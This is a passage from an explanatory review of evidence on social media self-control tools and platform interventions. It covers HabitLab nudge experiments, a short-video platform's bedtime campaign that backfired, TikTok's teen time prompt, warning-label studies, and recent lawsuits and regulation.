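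Pooling the trials can't remove a bias they share, such as participants expecting to feel better. It also mixes experiments in which almost everyone quit with experiments in which hardly anyone kept to the cap, so an average near zero could mean that cutting down doesn't help or that most people didn't cut down. The 2020 experiment largely avoids this second problem of people not cutting down, and it is the best single guide to how quitting one platform affects an adult's mood. It found a small improvement.

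### A cap someone else has chosen

Some participants agreed to limit social media to 30 minutes a day but spent more than two hours on it. This is some evidence of a self-control problem, especially as many of them exceeded the limit every week. But the researchers chose the limit. Some participants may have wanted to use social media less, while others may have tried the limit for a day and decided they preferred their old habits, and the usage logs would look the same for both groups.

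The people who quit Facebook in 2018 had similarly mixed feelings. About 80% said the break had been good for them. Several weeks after it ended, they reported using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group, and 5% still had their accounts deactivated after nine weeks. Allcott and colleagues also asked how much money they would want to stay off for another four weeks. Before the experiment, the typical user had wanted about $100, and the break lowered the amount people wanted by at most 14%. People seem to have learned that they could do with less Facebook, but most still didn't want to give it up.

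Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) reports on British pilots in which teenagers aged 13 to 17 tried restrictions such as a limit of 15 minutes a day. Limits seemed to last longer when other people supported and shared them than when a teenager faced them alone. The evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show how large the difference was.

Researchers testing a cap could first ask people for their own daily target, similar to the morning plans suggested earlier for comparing feeds. They could then separate failures of self-control from disagreement with the cap. For example, someone who wants to spend 150 minutes a day on social media and does so exceeds a 30-minute cap by two hours, even though they met their own target.

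## What happens when people use self-control tools for months

People who install a blocker at home choose it themselves, unlike the participants who had to keep to a researcher's 30-minute cap. But nobody pays them to keep it, and they can remove it in seconds. A tool that works for three weeks in a study may do little in ordinary life if people soon weaken it, delete it or scroll somewhere else.

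### What the short trials add up to

*Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2023) found 43 studies in the computing literature up to June 2021 that had evaluated a self-control tool. The studies lasted a median of 21 days and had a median of 36 participants, most often students. Only seven compared people using a tool with people using none.

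Nine studies reported enough data on time spent for a meta-analysis, but the reviewers dropped two because their results were extreme. For the other seven, they calculated Hedges' g, which is the difference between average use before and during the intervention, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely use varies from person to person). The pooled g was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.68). If people's use had a standard deviation of 40 minutes a day, this would be a fall of about 19 minutes a day (0.47 × 40).

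That figure probably overstates what the tools achieve. The reviewers compared people's use only with their own earlier use, even where a study had a control group, so the result includes any fall in use that would have happened anyway. When a study tested several versions of a tool, they counted only the most effective one. The effect also varied, and they would expect a new study of the same kind to find a g anywhere from 0.03 (almost nothing) to 0.91 (large). (The paper gives the total number of participants as 255, but the studies in its table add up to 232.) Another systematic review, *Digital self‐control interventions for distracting media multitasking*, rates overall confidence in its results as low because the studies were small and short.

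Only four of the 43 studies kept monitoring people after the tool was turned off. Monge Roffarello and De Russis report that time spent then gradually returned to nearly its old level, although the Oxford students who had used goal reminders still visited Facebook less often two weeks later.

### A tool that keeps changing

HabitLab, a Chrome extension from Stanford University, provides much longer records of ordinary use. Users choose the sites where they want to spend less time. When they visit one, HabitLab uses one of its "nudges", such as showing a running clock, hiding the news feed, making them wait ten seconds, or starting a countdown that closes the tab after a minute unless they ask for more time. Users found the extension through press coverage or the Chrome store, agreed to take part in research when they installed it, and received no payment.

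The extension counted time on a site only while its tab was in front, the screen was on, and the user had touched the mouse or keyboard within the past minute. It would miss most of a long video that someone watched without touching either. The researchers treated people as having left when their browser sent no data for more than two days and never resumed.

Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein suspected that people learn to ignore a nudge that never changes, as they do with banner adverts (*Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, 2018). In their first experiment, 217 new HabitLab users alternated between seeing the same nudge on every visit to a site and seeing one picked at random for each visit, with each period lasting one to seven days.

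When the nudge stayed the same, daily time on a site rose by an estimated 25% for each day that people had already seen the nudge. Growth at that rate can't last long, since it would almost quintuple the time in a week (1.25⁷ ≈ 4.8). The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 51%. It is reasonable evidence that a fixed nudge becomes less effective over time, but not of how quickly this happens.

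Rotating HabitLab's nudges cut time on a site from 146 to 96 seconds a day, or 34%, but it also made more people quit. After a week, 68% of those who started with a fixed nudge still had HabitLab, compared with 39% of those who started with rotation. A second experiment followed users for ten weeks. Among the 91 who had kept the default settings, those who got all the nudges in rotation quit at about twice the rate of those who got only one.

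### Counting the people who leave

An extension can't log people who have uninstalled it, so its later records describe only those who stayed. Judging the tool by those records alone leads to survivorship bias. Suppose 100 people who each spend an hour a day on social media install a blocker. Half of them delete it and return to their old habits, while the rest keep it and halve their use. The later records would show a 50% drop in use, but the drop across all 100 people would be 25%.

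| Invented example | People | Minutes a day before | Minutes a day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the tool | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Deleted it | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone who installed it | 100 | 60 | 45 |

The developer's logs would show a 50% cut, but the average cut among everyone who installed the blocker is 25%.

A tool that has no effect can appear to reduce social media use if heavy users are more likely to delete it. For example, if half the users spend 30 minutes a day on social media and the other half spend 90, the average is an hour. If all the heavy users then delete the tool, the average in its logs falls to 30 minutes, although nobody has cut back.

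Kovacs and colleagues compared the same people under both conditions, which removes much of this second problem. But they acknowledge that rotation may have driven out the people for whom nudges didn't work, which would make rotation look more effective than it was.

Even if the 34% is right, rotation may not have been better for the whole group. Suppose that people who leave go back to spending U seconds a day on a site and are otherwise like those who stay. After a week, the averages for everyone who started are:

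fixed nudge = (0.68 × 146) + 0.32U

rotating nudges = (0.39 × 96) + 0.61U

The two save the same amount of time overall if U, the time people without HabitLab spend on a site each day, is about 213 seconds. Above that, the fixed nudge saves more because more people keep it. The experiment had no period without nudges, so U is unknown.

### Why people drop a tool

When people uninstalled HabitLab, a form opened where they could give their reasons. Of the 751 who ticked at least one, 36% found the nudges annoying and 33% felt they didn't work. In the comments, some said the nudges were too easy to click past, while one person liked them but found them "a bit too much" on every page. Another had learned from HabitLab that they spent less than half an hour a day on Facebook and decided they didn't have a problem, so uninstalling doesn't always mean that the tool or the user failed. These answers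 may not represent the typical person who left, since only eight people from the first experiment filled in the form.

Some people had not understood that HabitLab would keep changing its nudges. In a third experiment, some of 93 new users saw a short notice that named each new nudge when it first appeared and explained the rotation. After a week, 79% of those who saw the notice still had HabitLab, compared with 44% of those who did not. Adding a switch to turn off the new nudge made little further difference (80%). The notices had no detectable effect on time spent, so they seem to have kept people using HabitLab without weakening the nudges.

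App store reviews also suggest that people have trouble finding a tool that suits them. *I finally felt I had the tools to control these urges* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2024) summarises analyses of these reviews. People most often want help concentrating on demanding or boring tasks, and many are frustrated that the tools they try don't match their goals. Reviewers want enough friction to help them resist temptation without becoming a nuisance, but they differ widely on how much that is. Tools that combine several types of features tend to get higher ratings, perhaps because two mild measures are less irritating than one severe one.

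A tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it works. Many tools have tens of thousands of users and a few have millions, but installation numbers don't show how many people kept a tool or used it less than they meant to. Ratings come only from people who chose to leave one. The HabitLab nudges for Facebook that drove away the fewest people only showed them how much time they had spent on the site, and these were among the least effective.

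### No nudge now, but ask me next time

People can also keep a tool installed but weaken it until it does nothing. In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) studied this by letting HabitLab users choose how demanding their nudges should be. Three experienced users had rated each nudge as easy, medium or hard, and nudges rated harder worked better. When HabitLab picked nudges at random on Facebook, the median visit lasted 199 seconds with no nudge, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

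New users chose a level of nudging when they installed the HabitLab extension. Most of the 8,372 who answered wanted nudges, usually easy ones, and "no intervention" was the least popular choice. The question then reappeared from time to time when they opened a site they had wanted to limit. Among the 1,240 people who answered at least 200 times, most began with nudges, but by the 200th answer 73% chose to have none.

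Those 1,240 people had kept HabitLab and visited their chosen sites often enough to answer 200 times. The group excludes people who disliked the nudges and uninstalled the extension early, and people who soon stopped visiting the sites. The 73% therefore describes only people who kept using both HabitLab and the sites.

Another study, with 644 users over 385 days, added a second question about whether HabitLab should ask again on the next visit or after an hour, a day or a week. The most common combination was no nudge now and the question again on the next visit. People kept turning the nudges off one visit at a time when they could have avoided the question for a week, apparently because they expected to want nudges again soon. Kovacs and colleagues compare them to dieters who promise themselves that each lapse will be the last. In the American experiment with time limits, people similarly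 underestimated how much they would use their phones in the coming weeks.

Another possible explanation is that some people wanted the question itself as a reminder, although it didn't measurably shorten their visits. Others may have installed HabitLab to get through a deadline and cared less about their browsing afterward.

The timing of the question probably mattered too. HabitLab users saw it just as they had opened Facebook or YouTube, when they were probably strongly tempted to turn off the nudges. In the American experiment, changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most participants kept a limit below their earlier use. They were paid to complete the study, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people keep stricter settings when they have to choose them in advance.

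Asking too often also drives users away. Kovacs and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 people to get the question on every visit, half of visits, a quarter of visits or none. People who got it on a quarter of visits left at a 22% lower rate than those who got it every time. Those who never got it did not leave at a significantly lower rate than those who always did. Over the 528-day experiment, 1,029 people, or 93%, left, so the frequency of the question mainly affected how soon they did.

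### Where the saved time goes

When people who keep using a tool spend less time on one site, they may spend more on another. *Conservation of Procrastination* (Kovacs, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,790 users of the Chrome extension and 782 users of a new HabitLab app for Android phones, which timed whichever app was open on the screen. A further analysis covered 82 people who had linked their phone and browser records.

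Each week, HabitLab randomly set each site or app a user had chosen to show a nudge on every visit or on about one visit in five. The researchers avoided turning nudges off completely because users expected to see them. More frequent nudges cut time on a chosen site by 8%, from 313 to 288 seconds a day. The effect on phones is unclear because the paper reports a 37% cut in its text, but its regression table implies only about 4%.

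To measure displacement, the researchers calculated what share of a person's visits to all their chosen sites or apps had triggered a nudge, and compared days when this share was high with days when it was low. In the browser, time on *other* sites fell by about 16% as the share went from none to all, which is the opposite of displacement. They suggest this is because Facebook, Reddit and Twitter link to other sites, so someone who spends less time on Facebook also comes across fewer newspaper articles.

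Links can hardly explain the whole result, because time on other sites fell by almost ten minutes a day, while time on the chosen sites fell by only about two. Some people may have closed the browser altogether. Others may have switched to a different browser, and that displacement would look like time saved in HabitLab's logs.

On phones, Kovacs and colleagues found no significant change in time on other apps, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. They estimated by regression that a full set of nudges cut time on the chosen apps by about three minutes a day and raised time on other apps by about six, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The data are therefore compatible with anything from no shift to other apps to a shift of all the saved time.

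The evidence on movement between devices is even weaker, because it comes from only 82 people. Nudging them more on their phones might have changed their time on the chosen sites in the browser by anything from a 32% fall to a 60% rise. For the effect of browser nudges on phone use, the range was from a 7% fall to a 22% rise. A moderate shift from laptop to phone, like the one some Oxford students described, could easily have gone unnoticed.

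Results are clearer in experiments that cut use by more, and they differ by tool. In the American studies, people moved about half of the time saved by limits, and essentially all of the time saved by quitting Instagram, to other apps on the same phone. Paying people to cut down caused no detectable shift to other apps.

HabitLab's results are hard to interpret partly because its effects are small. A person who saves 25 seconds a day on a site has little extra time to spend elsewhere, and phone use normally varies by much more than that from day to day.

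### Students who chose their own tools

HabitLab users chose which sites to limit, but the software largely determined which nudges they saw. To give people more choice, Lyngs and colleagues ran online workshops of about 70 minutes with Oxford's student counselling service. Of the students who attended between March 2021 and November 2022, 280 agreed to take part in the research. Students first wrote down what bothered them about how they used their devices and how they would like to use them. They then sorted 13 cards describing strategies, such as hiding parts of a website or working in timed bursts. They looked up tools for the strategies they liked and committed to trying one or two.

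Most students wanted more than a tool for one app. About 63% wanted to change how they used a device other than their phone, usually a computer. Their goals included using devices more deliberately and keeping work and leisure apart. Only about a third mentioned limiting how long or how often they used their devices.

The researchers sent a follow-up survey to some students after about one month and to the rest after three. Of the 146 who replied (52%), 95% still used at least one type of tool. The typical student had tried three and kept two. Those who replied and still used a tool make up only half of all 280 students, though the true share is probably higher, since some who didn't reply must have kept their tools too. The survey asked only whether students still used a strategy, so someone who used it once every few weeks could also answer yes.

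Students rated their control over their devices on a 12-question scale from 12 to 60 points. Among those who replied, the average rose by 7.9 points, or 0.93 standard deviations, which is a large improvement. When the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't reply had stayed the same, the improvement shrank to 0.56 standard deviations. The improvement was smaller after three months (0.87 among those who replied) than after one (1.13), and some students said in interviews that they had let their new habits slip.

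The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement the workshop caused. Students may have signed up when they were struggling most, and some would have recovered without help, as overuse scores fell in the control group of the Oxford Facebook experiment. Students who found two or more tools very useful improved more than the rest (1.21 standard deviations compared with 0.84). This may be because the tools helped, or because students who were already gaining control rated their tools more highly.

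The students' choices varied too much for one package to suit everyone. Of those still using at least two strategies, 91% had a unique combination, but some strategies were widely popular. Among students who tried hiding distracting features on websites, 55% found it very useful. Turning the screen grey was the second most commonly tried strategy, but only 54% of those who tried it kept using it.

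In interviews, students said that tools they had to start each time, such as a work timer, were harder to keep using than ones they could set up once and forget. One student had replaced YouTube's recommendations with a to-do list and never had to turn it on again. Another had stopped thinking about the missing news feed. Keeping the tool took these students no effort, whereas HabitLab's repeated question gave people new chances to turn the nudges off. Lyngs and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging people to set up automatic options where they can, such as a weekly blocking schedule, and to try only one tool at a time when the tools need starting for each use.

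## Reminders and limits run by the platforms themselves

Few people use self-control tools, and many who install one soon delete it. A platform can reach all its users by turning on a reminder or time limit by default, and it can build one into its own phone app, which outside developers can hardly alter. But platforms earn much of their money from adverts shown while people scroll, so a tool that sharply cut use would reduce that income. It therefore matters who tested a platform's tool and what they counted as success.

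### A bedtime message that kept people watching

In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran a campaign to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. The platform ran the campaign as a randomised experiment. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results and found that late-night use rose by 14.75%.

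The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign and left the rest with the normal feed. The researchers analysed 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half from each group.

The reminders had to compete for a place in the feed like any other video. For people in the campaign group, the software added a fixed bonus, b, to the score of every reminder between 1 and 5 a.m.:

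score = usual score + b

With the bonus, a reminder that would normally have ranked too low could reach the feed. The bonus stopped once a person had been shown a reminder, so each person got at most one boosted video. Many got none, because they didn't open the app at that hour or because the bonus was too small. About 18.5% of the campaign group got a reminder. In the control group, 2.3% got one through the normal ranking.

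| Change during the campaign week | Whole campaign group | People who got a reminder because of the campaign (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | Up 14.75% | Up 93% |
| Total time in the app | Up 2.18% | Up 13.5% |
| Time playing short videos | Up 2.71% | Up 16.8% |
| Time watching live streams | No significant change | No significant change |

The middle column compares the two groups as the platform assigned them, including people who never got a reminder. For the last column, the researchers scaled up that difference as in the Facebook deactivation experiment. They divided it by 16.2 percentage points, which is how much the campaign raised the chance of getting a reminder.

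The increase outlasted the campaign. Total time in the app stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Chance can't explain the main result. The analysis treated each person's eight days as separate observations, which overstates its precision because the same people tend to stay up night after night. At worst, the true margins of error are about 2.8 times (√8) as wide as reported, and the increases in late-night and total use would still be statistically significant. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the reminder group used it no more than the control group, as one would expect if the reminders caused the increase.

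The size of the effect is harder to believe. It implies that one short video nearly doubled a person's late-night use for the week, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

### How a reminder can retrain a feed

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the ranking software new information about its users' interests. Suppose a man enjoys videos of a certain comedian, but the software has estimated that celebrities don't interest him. It rarely shows him celebrity videos, so he has few chances to watch one and the estimate stays wrong.

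The bonus then puts the comedian's bedtime message into his feed at two in the morning. He watches to the end and perhaps likes it. The software records this as interest in the video, whatever he thought of the advice to sleep. When it next updates its estimates, it shows him more videos that appeal to people who like celebrities. The bonus no longer applies by then, but the new estimate remains, and he finds the feed more entertaining than before.

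In the campaign group's feeds, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9%, about anime by 2.2% and about celebrities by 1.5%, while the share about books fell by 2.4%. The types of video that had often appeared in the same feeds as celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain most, and this pattern continued for the next eight weeks. People also watched a larger proportion of what the software recommended in almost every category. The researchers infer that the software had become better at choosing videos within each category.

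These shifts are small, however. Celebrity videos rose from 2.03% to about 2.06% of the feed, or roughly one extra video every eight days for someone who gets 400 a day. The gains across all categories add up to about 0.4% of the average feed. Even if the whole change occurred among the people who got a reminder because of the campaign, it would amount to less than 3% of their feeds. That alone seems unlikely to nearly double their late-night use, so most of the increase would have to come from better choices within categories, which the researchers didn't observe directly.

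Cause and effect could also run the other way. If people watch more games and anime at night than during the day, a rise in late-night use would increase those shares even if the software had not adapted to anyone's tastes.

If the learning account is right, the reminders should also change the feed most for people whose interest in celebrities was still uncertain. The share of celebrity videos rose most among people who had been getting a moderate number of them, by 1.1% to 1.7%, and hardly changed among those who had been getting the most. But the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

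The main rival explanation is that the videos worked as advertising, either for celebrities or for the platform. Advertising for celebrities should have made people more likely to watch recommended videos mainly in categories related to celebrities, but the improvement was spread widely across categories. If the campaign had made people fonder of the platform as a whole, they might also have watched more live streams, but they didn't. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this second possibility. Learning by the ranking software plausibly explains the increase, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the increase occurred.

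### The celebrity or the reminder

The celebrities may have caused the whole increase, since a viewer might stay up to see more of a favourite singer without thinking about the bedtime message. The experiment can't rule this out because no participant saw the same celebrities talk about something else or saw a stranger give the bedtime message. The result therefore doesn't show that plain reminders backfire.

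A follow-up study could show one group a bedtime message from a celebrity, a second group a good-evening greeting from a celebrity, a third a bedtime message from a stranger, and a fourth no message. If the greeting kept people up as much as the celebrity's bedtime message did, the advice to sleep would make no difference. If the stranger's message also kept people up, reminders themselves would be the problem.

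The form of the reminder probably mattered too. It was another video in the feed, and users could swipe past it. Prompts that people install themselves appear outside the feed, so the software cannot rank them or recommend more of them. The Chinese result is therefore poor evidence against self-installed prompts.

The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use and it backfired, but it is less certain that it made people worse off. Under the two-selves model, the new feed might have held people's interest for longer or been harder to put down. The researchers had no survey answers that could distinguish the two, and they leave the effect on users' welfare as an open question. A company that counted only how many people watched the reminders would have judged the campaign a success. The researchers recommend that platforms track the effects of such campaigns for longer.

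### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok shows teenagers a time prompt after 60 minutes a day by default, and parents can choose limits between 40 minutes and two hours. When a group of American states sued TikTok in October 2024, they blacked out passages about its internal documents, but Kentucky's redactions were faulty. Kentucky Public Radio recovered the text by copying and pasting it, which revealed how TikTok had tested the feature (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*).

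According to Kentucky's complaint, teenagers' average time on TikTok fell from about 108.5 minutes a day before the 60-minute prompt to 107 minutes with it, a drop of 1.4%. If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, the average would have fallen by at least 48 minutes. The prompt achieved about 3% of that reduction.

According to the complaint, one of TikTok's measures of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that less screen time was not among the measures. The company allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day.

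A state selected these passages from TikTok's documents to support its case against the company. A TikTok spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He listed default time limits among the safeguards the company had introduced voluntarily. A judge has since sealed the complaint. News accounts of the test don't give the number of teenagers, how long it lasted or whether TikTok assigned the prompt at random, so it isn't clear whether 1.5 minutes is distinguishable from no effect.

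A small average change can also hide a useful effect on a few people. The average would fall by 1.5 minutes if one teenager in ten stopped 15 minutes earlier and the others ignored the prompt. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to know how many teenagers kept the default, changed it or tapped past the prompt, and the disclosed figures don't include any of these numbers.

The small effect is unsurprising, since TikTok set a 60-minute limit for every teenager, including those who didn't want to cut down. Users chose their own Phone Dashboard limits, which reduced use by 22 minutes a day. Those limits also closed the app and made some users wait for more time.

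TikTok also shows videos that suggest taking a break from scrolling. Allyn and colleagues report that one executive called them "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers, but "not altogether effective". This is an opinion unsupported by data. The North Carolina Department of Justice (2024) makes a similar allegation in its own complaint, listing the 60-minute limit among safety features that "do not work as represented".

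### Warnings that people expect to work

Four American states, California, Colorado, Minnesota and New York, have passed laws requiring platforms to warn people about health risks, as cigarette packets do. In an online experiment published in *JAMA Health Forum* in September 2026, Anna Grummon and colleagues compared possible wordings for such warnings with a reminder to take a break, modelled on TikTok's. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people’s social media use* summarises the results.

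The 1,012 participants were aged 13 to 29, and about half were teenagers. They saw 15 messages in random order, laid out as if on an Instagram page. The warnings covered subjects such as depression, anxiety, sleep, body image and addiction, and one used the wording from California's law. A message about seat belts served as the control. For each message, participants rated how much it discouraged them from wanting to use social media and how much it increased their awareness of the harms.

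Participants rated every warning as more effective than the seat-belt message, and every health warning except those about addiction as more effective than the break reminder. Warnings about depression, anxiety and mental health in general scored highest. Teenagers and adults gave similar answers.

The experiment measured participants' ratings, not their use of Instagram. They weren't scrolling when they saw the warnings, and the researchers didn't record whether they later spent less time on the app. The experiments on limits that acted as budgets showed that people are often wrong about what affects their use. Participants could also guess that a warning about depression should discourage them more than advice about seat belts.

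Repetition might also weaken a warning. Survey participants see each message once, but under a state law a person could see the same pop-up every day, and HabitLab's users seem to have responded less and less to a nudge that never changed. Grummon says the next step is to test whether warnings reduce use, and points out that a pop-up differs from a label printed on a packet.

A break reminder is meant to help someone stop at a particular moment, while a health warning gives a general reason to use social media less. A warning can also be persuasive without being accurate. One tested message read "using social media causes sleep problems", whereas California's wording mentions only an association with mental health harms.

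American courts have mostly considered whether a state may make companies display its message at all. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked Colorado's law because it probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). NetChoice, the trade association that won that ruling, sued over New York's law on 13 November 2026. In its announcement, it objects to the state using websites as its "mouthpieces" (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). California's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

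### The European case against TikTok

In February 2026, the European Commission went further than asking for better reminders and preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of its design, which the Digital Services Act requires it to do. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. It also accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors watch at night and how often people open the app.

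The Commission considers TikTok's time tools ineffective because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". It thinks parental controls may fail because parents need time and skill to set them up. It wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, adapting its recommendations, and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

The criticism of the time tools fits the experiments fairly well. Harder nudges shortened HabitLab users' visits more than easy nudges did, and the internal figures in Kentucky's complaint suggest that TikTok's prompt had little effect. But the Danish teenagers' answers showed that friction can reduce use without making people feel more in control. The Commission says it drew on TikTok's internal data, a review of the research and interviews with experts, though its summary gives no figures.

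There is less evidence for the proposed changes than for the complaint about the existing tools. None of the experiments described here tested turning off infinite scroll by itself. A night-time break that closes the feed for ten minutes may well help, but the Chinese campaign suggests that a friendly video placed in the feed might not.

TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

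By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision, but on 6 November it had issued another preliminary finding, about "rabbit holes" in TikTok's main feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it objects that the more people interact with videos about sadness or body image, the more of those videos the feed shows them. The same kind of feedback may have kept the Chinese viewers up, though their feeds moved towards games and anime.

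### A jury's verdict on Instagram and YouTube

A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

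Section 230 generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. They were relying on a distinction between format and content that researchers find hard to maintain. During the five-week trial, the defendants repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content.

The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence helped to harm K.G.M., but not which design change would have protected her. An experiment estimates an average effect across many people and can't show what caused any one person's illness. The small average benefit of quitting Facebook or Instagram in the 2020 experiment is compatible with serious harm to a few users, but doesn't show that such harm occurred. The participants were also adults, whereas K.G.M. started using social media as a child.

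Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The trial judge refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed notice of an appeal in July. So (2026) reports in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* that YouTube is also contesting the verdict. No ruling on appeal had emerged by early December. The outcome could affect thousands of similar lawsuits.

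### New York's rules on feeds for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, restricts how platforms rank feeds for minors. Platforms that offer an "addictive feed" as a significant part of their service need a parent's verifiable consent to show one to anyone under 18, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The term covers feeds personalised with information about the user or the device, but it can exclude search results and feeds of posts from accounts the user follows. Platforms also need a parent's permission to send minors notifications about addictive feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.

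New York published its final rules on 28 July 2026, and they are due to take effect on 25 January 2027. On 23 November, NetChoice asked a federal court to block them (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). NetChoice argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that adults who want to keep a personalised feed would have to give up some privacy to prove their age. The rules require platforms to offer a way to prove age without government identification.

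Courts have reached different results on related laws. In February 2026, a federal court blocked a Virginia law that would have set daily time limits for minors on social media (DLA Piper, *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked*, 2026). In August, a federal judge in California refused requests from TikTok, Meta and YouTube to block parts of that state's law on social media addiction (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

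The chronological-feed experiments are the closest evidence on what New York's rules might do, but they studied adults whose other platforms stayed the same. Facebook users given a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook. Instagram users given one spent less time on Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube. A New York teenager whose parents refuse consent would lose the personalised feed on every covered platform at once, so they would have fewer places to find another, though they could still switch to games or streaming.

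The rules would also affect users' friends, which could make the new feeds livelier or duller than those in the experiments. On TikTok, many teenagers follow few people they know, so a feed of followed accounts might contain little they want to watch. The rules cover how platforms choose posts and when they send notifications, so the feed could still scroll endlessly and play videos automatically.

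### Which measures have been tested

| Measure | Evidence on how much people use the platform |
|---|---|
| Celebrity bedtime videos in the feed | Randomised experiment with logged use; late-night use rose |
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt for teenagers | Company test known from a lawsuit; use fell by 1.5 minutes a day |
| TikTok's break videos | An executive's opinion, without figures |
| Health warnings | None from Grummon's experiment, which measured ratings |
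| Feeds without personalised ranking | Randomised experiments on adults, but none on minors |
| No notifications at night | Not tested separately in the experiments described here |
| Turning off infinite scroll after a time | Not tested separately in the experiments described here |

If New York's rules take effect, researchers could study how they affect minors by comparing people a few weeks under 18, who need a parent's consent for a personalised feed, with people a few weeks over 18, who don't. The two groups are otherwise much alike. If the rules reduce scrolling, average use should jump at the 18th birthday in New York but not in states without such a law. Comparing teenagers whose parents consent with those whose parents refuse would be misleading, because the families probably differ in other ways, including how closely parents supervise phones.

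Researchers would need the platforms' logs to measure the jump in use at 18, and some teenagers will have signed up with a false, older age. They would also need to ask users on both sides of their 18th birthday how long they had meant to spend, because a jump in minutes alone could mean either that 18-year-olds had lost some control or that they had regained a feed they enjoyed.
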